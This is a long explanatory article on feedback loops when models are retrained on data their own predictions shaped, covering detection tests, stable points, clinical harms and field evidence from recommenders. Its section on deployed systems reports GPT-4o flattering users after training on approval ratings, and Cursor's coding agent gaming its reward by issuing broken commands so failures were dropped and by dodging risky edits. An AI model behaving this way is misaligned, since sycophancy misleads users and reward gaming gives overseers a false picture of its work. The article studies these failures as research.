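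The strength of positive feedback also matters. *Positive Expectations Feedback Experiments and Number Guessing Games* (Sonnemans and Tuinstra, 2008) compares positive-feedback markets with b near 0.95 to a game with b = 2/3, in which players try to guess two thirds of the group's average guess. Players in the guessing game typically converge within four or five periods, while the markets converged slowly or not at all. The two designs also differed in participants' information and incentives, so Sonnemans and Tuinstra ran further experiments to separate these causes. They concluded that feedback strength was essential to the difference in convergence.

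A value near 0.95 can arise in one of the market designs they reviewed, where the current price is the sum of the expected next price and the average dividend, divided by one plus the interest rate. An interest rate of 5% makes b equal to 1/1.05, or 0.952. A rate of 50% would make b equal to 2/3, as in the guessing game. These experiments are good evidence that learners struggle as b approaches 1 from below. However, they do not measure b in any real market, and the learners were people, who can change their forecasting rule when it fails.

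### Telling the model's effect from outside change

Data can change for reasons unrelated to the model, so a gap between predictions and outcomes does not measure feedback. The Wisconsin scores consistently understated graduation rates. For example, white students who graduated at a rate of 80% had scores of around 0.35. Successful interventions would raise graduation rates above the scores, but if the labels changed those rates by only about five points, that effect can't explain a gap of 45 points.

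In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) propose a test that separates the two causes by replacing some of the model's predictions with an artificial pattern.

1. Divide the range of one input into bands, and predict 1 and 0 in alternate bands, like the squares of a checkerboard.
2. After a fixed number of cases, called a trial, swap the predictions. Repeat this for many trials.
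3. For each class, compare the start and end of every trial to see whether cases of that class became more common where the pattern predicted them correctly, and where it predicted them wrongly.
4. Use a statistical test to check whether these two sets of changes differ.

If the predictions influence later cases, changes in those cases should follow the swaps. A change from outside usually won't follow the swaps, so it should affect both sets alike.

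Gower-Winter and colleagues tested the method on simulated streams of 100,000 cases, usually with 1,000 cases per trial. It detected self-defeating feedback in 4% of runs at the weakest setting, 50% at a setting ten times as strong, and at least 94% at the two strongest settings. With no feedback, it raised a false alarm in 10% of these runs. Across all the experiments, the false-alarm rate ranged from 0 to 20%, although the researchers had set the test's significance level at 1%. A single positive result is therefore weaker evidence than its p-value suggests.

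They also tried two standard detectors. One monitors the input data. When they paired it with a simple threshold model, it reliably detected all but the weakest feedback, but it can't distinguish feedback from outside change. The other monitors prediction errors and failed in every test, because self-reinforcing feedback can lower a model's error rate. A team that monitors only accuracy could therefore miss this feedback completely.

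The checkerboard test has several weaknesses:

- It needs enough cases of each class. On a credit-card dataset where only 0.172% of cases were positive, it failed to detect feedback in both classes.
- Outside change can confuse it if a group of cases drifts from one band to another within a trial.
- It finds little once the loop has settled, because the distribution of cases no longer changes. When the threshold model handled a quarter of the cases, detection had already fallen noticeably.
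- It looks for changes that build up during a trial, so it would miss an immediate response, such as extra clicks on whichever result is first.
- It requires deliberately wrong predictions, which may be unethical in medicine or lending.

The test also shows only whether feedback exists. To choose a damping method, a developer needs to know the sign and size of b as well.

### What simulated benchmarks can show

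The datasets in those tests were partly artificial too. Gower-Winter and colleagues knew of no real dataset with confirmed feedback, so they added feedback to existing data on water quality, loans and credit cards. Most of the algorithm papers discussed earlier also set the feedback strength in a simulator. At least four used the same public credit-scoring records and assumed a rule for how applicants would change their features.

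The strengths they chose range from ε = 0.0001 to ε = 100, a factor of a million. The choice of strength can determine which method performs better, as it did in the earlier comparison between deploying after every observation and batching. A lender can't use these results to choose between the two methods without knowing how its own applicants respond.

Simulations are useful for checking a theory's predictions, comparing methods under identical conditions, or finding cases where a method fails. They provide much weaker evidence that a method will work in practice, especially when the method assumes the same form of response built into the simulator. Testing it with several feedback strengths, both positive and negative feedback, and an abrupt response would at least show how much its advantage depends on how the simulator was set up.

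### Measuring b in one system

A team can measure both halves of the loop with a single experiment. It randomly divides people into two groups, deploys a slightly different model to each group at the same time, and waits for people's responses to settle. It then retrains a separate copy of the model on each group's data. b is the difference between the retrained models divided by the difference between the deployed ones.

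Suppose the deployed models predict 5 and 5.5, and the retrained models predict 5.3 and 5.9. The gap has grown from 0.5 to 0.6, so b is 1.2. If an outside change had also raised every outcome by 1, the retrained models would have predicted 6.3 and 6.9, and the estimate of b would still be 1.2. The same change could distort the estimate from the earlier method, which calculates b from successive models.

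The experiment needs the most data when b is close to 1, where the choice of remedy changes. If individual outcomes have a standard deviation of 1 and the two predictions are 0.1 apart, 20,000 people per group give a standard error of 0.1 for the estimate of b, which is enough to distinguish b = −1.5 from b = 0.9. But an estimate of 0.9 is two standard errors below 1 only with 80,000 people per group.

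People in one group must also be unaffected by the other group's model. Drivers share roads, so if a navigation service changed the forecast for only 1% of them, congestion would hardly change and b would appear close to zero. The service would have to assign whole cities to each model instead.

The team should estimate b separately for different kinds of case, because an average can hide opposite problems. If half the items have b = −1.5 and the other half have b = 1.4, the average is −0.05, but the two groups need different remedies.

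## Whether a stable loop has settled on a good model

A developer who knows the feedback strength b can predict whether retraining will settle, but not whether the final model will be worth keeping. Supporters of stability point out that the final model fits the world it helped to create. Critics reply that it may still be a poor choice, and that developers can't detect this from the loop's own data.

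### The case for stopping at a stable point

Perdomo and colleagues think a decision-maker would want a stable model. Its predictions match the outcomes that follow from acting on them, and the decision-maker can stop retraining unless the world changes for other reasons.

When feedback is weak, a stable model is also close to the best one. In the coin example, where L is 1, ε is 0.25 and γ is 2, the 2020 bound of 2Lε/γ on the distance between them is 0.25, and the actual distance is 0.133. If the feedback were ten times weaker, with ε at 0.025, the bound would fall to 0.025 and the actual distance to 0.005. The extra loss from stopping at the stable model would fall about 300-fold, from 0.0089 to 0.00003. A system with feedback as weak as the Wisconsin estimate would probably gain little accuracy from searching for the optimum.

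A developer at a stable point cannot tell how large this extra loss is. On data collected under the coin's stable model, the 0.4 model has a loss of 0.197 and the stable model 0.179, so a developer comparing them would reject the better one. Moving from 0.267 to 0.4 raises the loss on current data by 0.018. Deploying the 0.4 model then changes the data and lowers the loss by 0.027, an effect Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering, but the developer cannot see this decrease before deployment.

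### When retraining converges to the worst model

Miller and colleagues prove that a loop's only stable point can have the highest performative risk of any model, by an arbitrarily large margin. In their example, the outcome z equals εθ and the loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ².

To illustrate the formula, suppose a bus company runs θ buses an hour, up to a limit of 10. Each bus carries 0.8θ passengers, because more people ride when buses are frequent. Each passenger pays one unit, and running the buses costs θ²/2. The loss is costs minus fares, and β and γ both equal 1.

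If the company treats the number of passengers per bus as fixed, its best choice is to run as many buses as each bus has passengers. With 10 buses, each carries 8 people, so the company cuts the service to 8 buses and expects profit to rise from 30 to 32. But some riders leave, each bus now carries 6.4 people, and profit falls to 19.2. Cutting to 6.4 buses lowers profit to 12.3. The loop converges to no buses and no profit, although keeping 10 buses would have earned 30.

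In general, b equals εβ/γ here, and the performative risk is γ(1/2 − b)θ². Retraining moves θ toward 0 whenever b is between −1 and 1, but 0 has the highest risk if b is above 1/2. The loop therefore converges to the worst model when b is between 1/2 and 1, that is, when ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β. With the data held fixed, the slope of the loss is γ(1 − b)θ, so moving θ toward 0 lowers the loss. The data's response adds −γbθ to the slope, which has the opposite effect and is the larger of the two terms once b exceeds 1/2.

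The 2020 bound is too loose to help in this range. In the example, it equals 2b times the largest permitted θ, so once b exceeds 1/2 it is larger than the distance from 0 to that limit. For the bus company, the bound only guarantees that the best service is within 16 buses of zero, but the limit is already 10.

This is a worst case that depends on the loss function. In the one-number loop with squared error and a fixed spread of outcomes, the stable point is also the optimum. In Miller and colleagues' example, the problem disappears when the feedback is self-defeating, because 0 then has the lowest risk. So a developer can't judge the danger from b alone.

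### A policy that retraining never changed

*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, October 2025) reports a simulation in which retraining never left its starting point. The environment had five states and four actions. The reward for an action equalled the probability that the deployed policy would choose it, so making an action more likely also made it more rewarding.

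The starting policy chose each action 25% of the time. Under that policy, all four actions earned the same reward and led to each state equally often, and the objective included a bonus for varied choices. Keeping the even policy was therefore the best response to the environment it had created. Chen and Huang's method, a form of derivative-free search, moved away from the even policy and reached higher values.

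The even policy earns a total discounted reward of 5, the lowest possible, while a policy that always takes the same action in each state earns 20. The gap is much smaller when the bonus for variety is included: the even policy then scores about 18.9, and the best possible score is 20.6. Starting from a slightly different policy would not have helped, because each retraining would roughly halve a small deviation from the even policy.

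The experiment is good evidence that retraining can get stuck, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens, because the environment was artificial and perfectly symmetrical at the start. The escape also used about 800,000 policy evaluations, from 401 rounds with 2,000 altered policies in each. In a live service, each evaluation would require a deployment.

### When the first model decides the outcome

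If ρ is below 1, a loop has only one stable point. Under stronger feedback it may have several, and the first model can determine which one the loop reaches.

Suppose doctors give intensive treatment only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 50%. In a group of similar patients, 70% survive with the treatment and 20% without it. If the first model predicts 55%, doctors treat the group and retraining settles on 70%. If it predicts 45%, they withhold treatment and retraining settles on 20%. Both final models predict survival correctly, but the second is correct because an early underestimate led doctors to withhold treatment.

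Smaller steps don't help, since a model that starts at 45% still moves down toward 20%. An experiment that deploys two slightly different models wouldn't detect the feedback either, because it appears only when a prediction crosses 50%. Predictions of 19% and 21% lead to the same treatment, so the measured b is zero.

Looking for the performative optimum leads to a worse outcome for patients in this case. The average squared error is 0.21 for the model that predicts 70% and 0.16 for the one that predicts 20%, so the model with the lowest performative risk is the one under which four fifths of the patients die.

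### Accurate predictions that harm patients

The AUC, a popular measure of medical models, can miss a similar failure. It is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who had the outcome than to a random patient who did not. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer people because of the side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and continues radiotherapy only for patients with the best predicted survival. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws it from the patients who benefit most.

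A policy based on a model can harm patients while improving the model's measured performance. Suppose half the patients have fast-growing tumours. With radiotherapy, 40% of them survive for six months, compared with 70% of patients with slow-growing tumours. Without it, survival in the fast-growing group falls to 20%. Withholding radiotherapy from that group lowers overall survival from 55% to 45%, but raises the model's AUC from 0.65 to 0.75 because the two groups' survival rates now differ more.

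A calibration check, which compares predicted rates with observed ones, would at first reveal the change, because the model predicts 40% survival for the fast-growing group and only 20% survive. Retraining then lowers the prediction to 20%, which removes the discrepancy but leaves the harmful policy in place.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a treatment helps everyone and the hospital gives it only to patients with a good predicted outcome, the AUC cannot fall after deployment. They also show that how to interpret a change in AUC depends on whom the hospital treated before deployment and whom it treats now.

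| Treated under the model | Treated before | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high predicted risk | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high predicted risk | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

In the last row, doctors use the risk score to help high-risk people who previously got no treatment, which is a common hope for such scores. If the treatment works, those people's outcomes become more like everyone else's and the AUC falls. A hospital that withdrew the model because of this drop would be withdrawing a model that was helping patients.

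Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions, because its predictions could have stayed correct only if outcomes had not changed.

These proofs cover a single yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. They show that a model can be accurate and still cause harm, but they do not measure harm in any real hospital. But doctors do use predictions to decide whom to treat. Prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer, such as the Manchester score, are meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile.

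### Updating a score that has already guided treatment

When doctors use a score to help high-risk patients, retraining can make a real danger appear small. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a drug that raises the risk of emergency admission. Suppose the risk is 10% without the drug and 30% with it, and doctors respond to the score by taking 80% of users off the drug. Of the patients who were taking the drug when the score was calculated, only 14% are then admitted. A new score fitted to these records would estimate that the drug adds 4 percentage points of risk instead of 20. If doctors relied on the new score and stopped withdrawing the drug, admissions would rise again.

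They make the same point about influenza. Risk assessments lead people to get vaccinated, vaccination lowers the observed risk, and a model trained on the new data then makes vaccination seem unnecessary.

In their analysis of repeated updating, a higher score always leads to more intervention and therefore a lower risk. Each kind of patient therefore has exactly one stable score, and successive scores alternate above and below it. If b at that score is −1 or lower, the scores end up swinging between two values unless they start exactly at the stable one. If the response is weak enough, they converge to the stable score, which is biased because it equals the risk that remains after the treatment it prompts. Smaller steps can stop the swings, but they lead to the same biased score.

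Liley and colleagues also show that fitting the score with a better method can make it perform worse in use, because each new score changes the outcomes used to judge it. A hospital that judged the method only by this performance might reject an improvement.

### Groups that lose out at a stable point

Both kinds of clinical bias can fall mainly on one group. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider patients who have historically received poor care. An accurate model predicts worse outcomes for them than for similar patients elsewhere. If doctors respond by withholding an effective treatment, the poor outcomes continue and the model remains accurate.

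A group can also disappear from the data. Suppose a voice assistant has a single setting m, and the best value is 0 for one group of speakers and 1 for another. People stop using the assistant if m is more than 0.5 away from their best value. If 30% of the initial users belong to the second group, the value of m with the lowest squared error is 0.3. The second group then leaves, and the next retraining sets m to 0.

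The average loss has fallen from 0.21 to zero, so the assistant is now perfect by the usual measure. This setting is both a stable point and a performative optimum. A setting of 0.5 would have kept both groups, but with a loss of 0.25. The average excludes the people who left, just as the policing model received no discoveries from areas without patrols.

Few papers study disparities within this framework. Perdomo and colleagues cite earlier work by Hashimoto and colleagues on how repeated retraining affects the disparity between groups. In *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (2025), Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues wrote that they knew of only one other paper on performative prediction that studied properties besides accuracy, a 2024 study of fairness and polarization by Jin and colleagues.

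### When lower loss means more predictable people

A developer can lower the loss by making people easier to predict, which is an objection to aiming for the performative optimum if stable points are unreliable. In the coin example, the optimum does this by exaggerating the coin's bias.

Tsoy and colleagues studied this effect for yes-or-no outcomes that respond linearly to a forecast. As with the coin, a developer who minimizes performative risk will accept a larger gap between the forecast and the true probability if this makes the outcome sufficiently more certain.

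Tsoy and colleagues consider a drug with a placebo effect. Suppose the cure rate is a quarter of the published estimate plus three quarters of 70%. If the company publishes 70%, then 70% of patients recover, and the average squared error is 0.210. The estimate with the lowest performative risk is 80%, which leads to a cure rate of 72.5% and an error of 0.205. The company then overstates the cure rate by 7.5 percentage points to reduce the error by 0.005. More patients recover, but they note that such exaggeration may make it harder to find the most effective drug on the market.

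Stronger feedback can make the exaggeration extreme. If the published estimate accounts for half of the cure rate, the optimal estimate is always 0% or 100%. Take two drugs that would cure 52% and 48% of patients if their published estimates were accurate. The optimal estimates are 100% for the first and 0% for the second, and publishing them changes the cure rates to 76% and 24%. Plain retraining that began with the accurate estimates would have kept the cure rates at 52% and 48%.

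In Tsoy and colleagues' model, the bias of plain retraining fades to zero in the long run, whether feedback is self-reinforcing or self-defeating. Retraining also leaves the long-run average outcome at its natural level when feedback is self-reinforcing, but when feedback is self-defeating, it moves that average further from the natural level than the optimum does.

Minimizing long-run loss can also produce the kind of oscillation that damping is meant to stop. When a navigation service updates its predictions faster than drivers can adapt, and the self-defeating feedback is strong, the forecasts with the lowest long-run loss make traffic swing between two roads.

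The analysis covers only one average outcome and a linear response. But Tsoy and colleagues expect the preference for less uncertain outcomes to extend to many other distributions, because the expected error for those distributions also combines the forecast's inaccuracy with the outcome's uncertainty.

### Judging the loop by its results

A third standard is the loop's effect on the people it affects, such as whether patients recover or good videos reach viewers. In Liley and colleagues' formula for medicine, the hospital minimizes the expected number of bad outcomes, subject to a limit on the total cost of intervening. To do this, it can change the score, the way doctors respond to it, or both.

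To use this standard, the developer must know how much an action helps each kind of person, which an accurate risk score doesn't measure. Suppose two equally large groups of patients have untreated risks of 50% and 35%, and doctors' effort is proportional to the score. The effort prompted by each point of the score lowers the first group's risk by 0.6 points but does nothing for the second group. The scores settle at 31% and 35%, and both are accurate. Doctors now put more effort into the patients they can't help than into those they can, and 33% of all patients have a bad outcome. Moving the same total effort to the first group would cut this to 23%, if the reduction in risk stayed proportional to effort.

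The developer can estimate such effects from a randomized trial or a hold-out group if the hospital also records which treatments patients received. Smaller harms require larger samples to detect. At the usual 5% significance level, a trial would need about 390 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in survival from 55% to 45%. For a fall from 55% to 54%, it would need about 39,000 in each. Some outcomes also take years to observe, as graduation did in Wisconsin.

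For a recommender, the equivalent is a measure of quality that does not depend on how prominently the platform displays an item. Randomly assigning positions makes click rates comparable, but an item can attract clicks without satisfying or teaching anyone, so a platform meant to provide satisfaction or learning must measure those separately.

Someone also has to choose which outcomes count. The hospital in the radiotherapy example wanted to spare patients from side effects, so longer survival alone would not be enough to judge its policy. Judging a model by its accuracy avoids this choice only because accuracy does not measure outcomes.

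### Observations that could expose a frozen error

Retraining once more and finding no change is weak evidence that a model is good. Several other observations could reveal an error that the loop no longer corrects:

- An archived model does badly on new data. If a model was calibrated before deployment and is not afterwards, something has changed the outcomes, and a comparison with people whom the model did not affect can show whether the model was responsible. In the radiotherapy example, the old prediction of 40% would reveal the fall to 20% even after retraining had hidden it.
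- Similar populations settle on different models. If two hospitals have comparable patients but their models predict 70% and 20% survival, their starting models or treatment rules may have decided the outcome.
- A very different model produces better results in a randomized trial. The change must be large enough to alter what people do. In the survival example, a prediction of 25% would reveal nothing, while one of 55% would lead to treatment and show that 70% can survive.
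- People are missing from the data. Comparing current users with those at launch, group by group, would have revealed that the voice assistant lost 30% of its users while its measured loss fell to zero.
- Updates keep going in the same direction. Around a stable point, sampling noise should push the model up about as often as down, so twelve consecutive moves in one direction would occur by chance about once in 2,000 times. Such a run suggests that an early error is still fading or that the world is drifting.
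- Predictions and outcomes still differ after retraining. If the training objective includes a penalty toward a reference model, a persistent gap may be an error inherited from that reference.

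## What happened when deployed systems were retrained on their own users

Public evidence about live retraining loops comes mainly from company statements and from field experiments on recommenders. The companies usually changed several things at once, so their accounts are better evidence of what went wrong than of which stabilizer would have helped.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

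OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains GPT‑4o updates by reinforcement learning on several reward signals. One update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) in check. The company's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback.

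A modest change in the reward weights can greatly increase flattery. Suppose an amount x of flattery adds x to the ratings signal and subtracts x²/2 from the primary signal. The total reward is highest at x = 0.11 when the primary signal has 90% of the weight, and at x = 0.43, almost four times as much flattery, when it has 70%. OpenAI has not published the real weights.

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, but none of the ones required for deployment measured sycophancy. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive user signals. The company's A/B tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among other measures, so OpenAI was partly judging the model by the same signal that had helped train it.

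OpenAI was already waiting between deployments, with five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. It published no comparison with smaller steps, a stronger primary signal or an update without the ratings, so outsiders cannot isolate the effect of each. In its posts, OpenAI also described only one update and did not say which model's answers users had rated. The posts are good evidence that training on approval can make a model worse, but not that repeated retraining amplified the error.

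### Why approval can be stable and wrong

Suppose people ask a chatbot about a flawed business plan. An honest answer gets a thumbs-up from 60% of them and an agreeable answer gets one from 80%, but people who receive the honest answer are less likely to lose money. Retraining on these ratings favours the agreeable answer, and so does the next round of ratings, so the loop settles on that answer.

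If people rate each answer the same way whichever model is deployed, the feedback strength b is zero and there is no oscillation to damp. Smaller steps only delay the result. A developer who moved a tenth of the remaining distance toward the agreeable answer with each of five updates in a year would be 41% of the way there by the end of it. Larger batches would give a more precise estimate of the 80%, and showing both answers at random would confirm that people prefer the agreeable one. A penalty toward a fixed reference model would help if that model were more honest, but it could equally preserve any flattery the model already had.

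Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in human evaluators to make responses look better without improving them. Ratings collected immediately after an answer are especially vulnerable to this because users have not yet seen what happens when they follow the answer. After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction.

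In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), Pinterest tested a recommender with a reward based on what users did after an immediate action such as saving an image. Live tests on 1.5% of home feed traffic for three to four weeks found significant improvements in time spent and in the number of sessions with a meaningful action. These later outcomes can reveal some errors that immediate clicks miss, but a feed that encouraged compulsive use could also raise both measures.

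### Coding models updated several times a day

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, updates its models from live use much more often. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to deploy a new version and collect users' responses for the next training step.

A simplified version of the reward gives 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. The average reward is positive when the chance of acceptance is above 25%, so the model should show nothing below that point. Cursor reported that the retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so for the same number of requests, users accepted only about 1% more suggestions, and most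 of the gain came from interrupting them less.

This reward can make an error hard to correct, because a model that shows no suggestions gets no evidence about which ones users would have accepted. Suppose users would accept 40% of a certain kind of suggestion, but the model shows it only 1% of the time. For a simple policy that chooses between showing and hiding it, the training signal is about 25 times weaker than if the model showed it half the time. Random variation in the model's behaviour still provides some evidence, but Jain gives no figures that separate its effect from that of frequent deployment.

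The acceptance rate also ignores what happens to code after a programmer accepts it. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports a 12% higher acceptance rate and 20% more accepted and retained characters for its Copilot completion model. The second measure excludes code that programmers accept but soon delete, so it is a better guide to usefulness, although programmers can also keep faulty code.

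*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) described a similar loop for Cursor's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands. Cursor could release a new version about every five hours. Each cycle used billions of tokens from user interactions, and the company tested for significant regressions before deployment. In an A/B test, the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response delays fell by 10.3%.

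Jackson and colleagues prefer short intervals because the data then come from nearly the same model they are updating. They expect training on older data to increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. They also use large batches because the reward is noisy. The published results come from the whole procedure, and no parallel version used a different interval, batch size or test before release.

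The agent found two ways to exploit its reward:

- Cursor originally discarded examples in which the agent issued an invalid command to one of its tools. The agent began issuing broken commands on tasks that it was likely to fail, which removed those failures from the training data. Cursor fixed this by counting broken commands as negative examples.
- Part of the reward depended on the agent's edits, and it received no penalty for code that it didn't write. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. Cursor noticed the falling editing rate and changed the reward.

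In the first exploit, the model's own actions determined which examples reached training, as happens when a policing model receives no reports from unpatrolled areas. If a task succeeds 20% of the time and the reward is +1 for success and −1 for failure, attempting it earns −0.6 on average. A broken command gets the example discarded, which amounts to a reward of zero, so the model does better by issuing one. Slower updates would not have changed which option earned more.

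Jackson and colleagues argue that live users make such exploits harder to sustain, because people trying to finish their work will object. That argument assumes that the reward reflects what users need and that users recognize the fault. In the GPT-4o case, many users approved of the behaviour that OpenAI later judged harmful. Reward exploitation also occurs outside live loops. Cursor found it again when training Composer 2.5, a later version of the agent, on artificial tasks such as rebuilding deleted features.

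### Restoring an old model is not damping

OpenAI's withdrawal was a rollback, restoring an earlier model after noticing harm, whereas damping acts beforehand. A rollback limits how long people encounter a bad model, but it doesn't remove the cause of the error. In the one-number loop with s = 1 and b = 1.5, restoring the first model after five rounds returns the prediction from 13.2 to 0, but five more rounds of the same retraining raise it to 13.2 again.

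Ratings of a faulty model's answers also stay in the training data after the model is rolled back. If a developer trains on the last 60 days of ratings, weighted equally, and the faulty model was live for four of those days, nearly 7% of the ratings are of its answers. Users' expectations may have changed in the meantime too, so restoring the old model may not bring back the old outcomes.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over problems with deception, personality or other behaviour, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to add sycophancy evaluations, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early and announce even subtle changes. The checks happen before release, so they can prevent harm that a rollback would only shorten. However, they don't alter the update, and they catch only problems that someone measures or notices.

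A check against the previous version can also miss a slow decline. Suppose a company updates a model every five hours, and each version is 0.1% worse than the last, which is too little for the company's tests to detect. After 30 days and 144 versions, the model is 13% worse. Also comparing each version with a fixed earlier model would reveal the decline. Unlike a reference penalty, this comparison doesn't pull the new model toward the old one.

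### How often a recommender retrains

*TransAct* (2023) describes a live test of a Pinterest model that ranks images on the home feed using people's most recent actions. Each group contained 1.5% of the feed's visitors. The new model increased the number of images saved from the feed by 11% and reduced the number hidden by 10%. Its advantage over the old model shrank over two weeks without retraining. Retraining both models on fresh data preserved more of that advantage, and Pinterest chose to retrain twice a week.

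This comparison tests retraining against leaving a model fixed, but it does not compare retraining intervals. The new model also reduced the variety of topics people saw by 2 to 3%. Pinterest limited that reduction to 1%, without lowering the number of saves, by randomly hiding a window of recent actions from the model during training. Hiding recent actions plausibly weakens the link between what a person just clicked and what the feed shows next, though the test did not measure the feedback itself.

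*Monolith* (2022) reports that ByteDance compared continual with batch training on a live advertising model. On each of seven days, AUC was 14% to 18% higher with continual training. This is evidence of better short-term prediction, but it doesn't show whether users or advertisers were better off. The company also simulated different update intervals on recorded advertising data. Shortening the interval from five hours to one raised AUC from 79.66% to 79.78%, and shortening it to 30 minutes added only 0.02 percentage points. This simulation contained no retraining loop, because the recorded clicks could not change in response to the new models.

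*Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (2025) describes a newer system that updates part of a recommender within minutes and copies in a full set of parameters from a training cluster every hour. The hourly copy is meant to prevent model drift from accumulating. It may keep the quick updates close to the fully trained model, but if the cluster keeps learning from the same users, the loop also shapes the cluster's parameters, so copying them cannot provide the stability of a fixed reference.

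### What exploration changed in live recommenders

The most informative field tests concern exploration, which means deliberately showing users items whose appeal is uncertain. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports four such tests on a Google short-video platform with billions of users.

| Change tested | Share of users | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserving slots for new and little-seen videos | 5%, with 5% of videos | 3 months | About 50% more videos passed thresholds of 10,000 to 10 million positive interactions |
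| Ranking by a random draw from the model's range of uncertainty | 0.3% per group | 6 weeks | More satisfied daily users, and 1.25% more topics with positive interactions per user |
| Randomly removing part of each user's catalogue | 5% per group | 4 weeks | Fewer satisfied daily users, with a loss that grew over time |
| Training on data collected with exploration | 5% | 3 months | A gain in satisfaction that kept growing |

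In the first test, Su and colleagues counted only the interactions a video received under ordinary ranking, after it had left the exploration slots, so the extra slots could not inflate the count directly. The catalogue test linked a larger choice of videos to satisfaction, but this link is less direct because removing videos at random is not the reverse of helping new ones find an audience. The researchers also warn that the benefit of a larger catalogue may level off.

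The test of training data comes closest to isolating a stabilizer's effect. Data came from two groups of users, one with exploration and one without. Two other groups, both without exploration, received recommendations from models trained on those two datasets. Differences in satisfaction between the second pair of groups therefore reflected what the models had learned, not exposure to uncertain videos.

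Systems can also explore with little loss of engagement. In *Online Matching* (2023), 6% of user traffic explored a tenth of a collection of roughly ten million recent videos, and overall engagement fell by 0.05%. *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem* (2025) reports a live test in which a better-targeted system used fewer exploratory displays, enlarged the set of items available for recommendation and made users more satisfied with the items explored.

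These experiments provide good evidence that exploration can uncover errors about neglected items, but little evidence that it prevents oscillation or runaway, because none reported that the loop was unstable without exploration. Su and colleagues' main measure of satisfaction also relies on a model, which predicts how people would answer a survey. If that model is wrong in the same cases as the recommender, it may predict that people are satisfied with bad recommendations.

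### When both sides of a test learn from the same data

Ordinary A/B tests can miss the effects of a retraining loop. If two versions of a recommender both train on everyone's data, each learns from the other's choices. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) calls the resulting error symbiosis bias. A version that explores gets worse results while it shows uncertain items, but its competitor learns from the same data without having to show them, so the test understates the benefit of exploration.

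The one-number loop shows how much a test can miss. Suppose a new feature directly raises average outcomes by 1, and the company retrains both groups' models on the same pooled data. Both groups receive the same prediction, so the test measures a difference of 1. If the company then deploys the feature to everyone and b is 0.5, retraining eventually raises the total gain to 1/(1 − 0.5), or 2. At b = 0.9 the gain would be 10, and at b = −1.5 it would be 0.4. Pinterest reported a larger improvement when it deployed TransAct to all users than in its 1.5% test, and attributed the difference to positive feedback. The result is consistent with that explanation, but other conditions may have changed between the test and the full release.

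Brennan and colleagues compared three remedies:

- Separate training data, so that each version learns only from its own users.
- Separate users and items, so that users in one group see only that group's items.
- Clusters of similar users, such as countries, with everyone in a cluster receiving the same version.

In the simplest model, where data from either version help both versions equally, splitting the data in half leaves half the original bias, because each version has less to learn from. Clustering leaves a share of the bias equal to the share of influence that crosses between clusters, so if 30% crosses, 30% of the bias remains. In simulations with 100 users and 1,000 items, however, separating both users and items usually reduced bias most and clustering least. The worst ordinary tests overstated how often people chose the recommended items nearly tenfold.

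Brennan and colleagues also examined a live test that increased recommendations of recent content in 25% of countries. Users in untreated countries engaged more with recent content if their country's viewing was similar to that of treated countries, so data collected in one country apparently changed recommendations in another. The researchers caution that this before-and-after comparison does not establish how much of the bias good clusters would remove.

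### The missing experiment

No public study has compared different damping methods live on the same loop. Su and colleagues' test of training data provides much of the design for such a study, but a decisive version would compare several methods on outcomes that none of the competing loops had shaped. On a video platform, it could work as follows.

1. Divide similar users and videos into many separate loops of equal size. Start every loop with the same model, and let each train only on its own data.
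2. Randomly assign each loop to full retraining, smaller steps, longer waits, a fixed-reference penalty, exploration or estimation of the response. Keep the model architecture and the reward identical.
3. In half of the loops under each method, introduce a known error by underrating a random 1% of videos. Measure how long each method takes to correct it.
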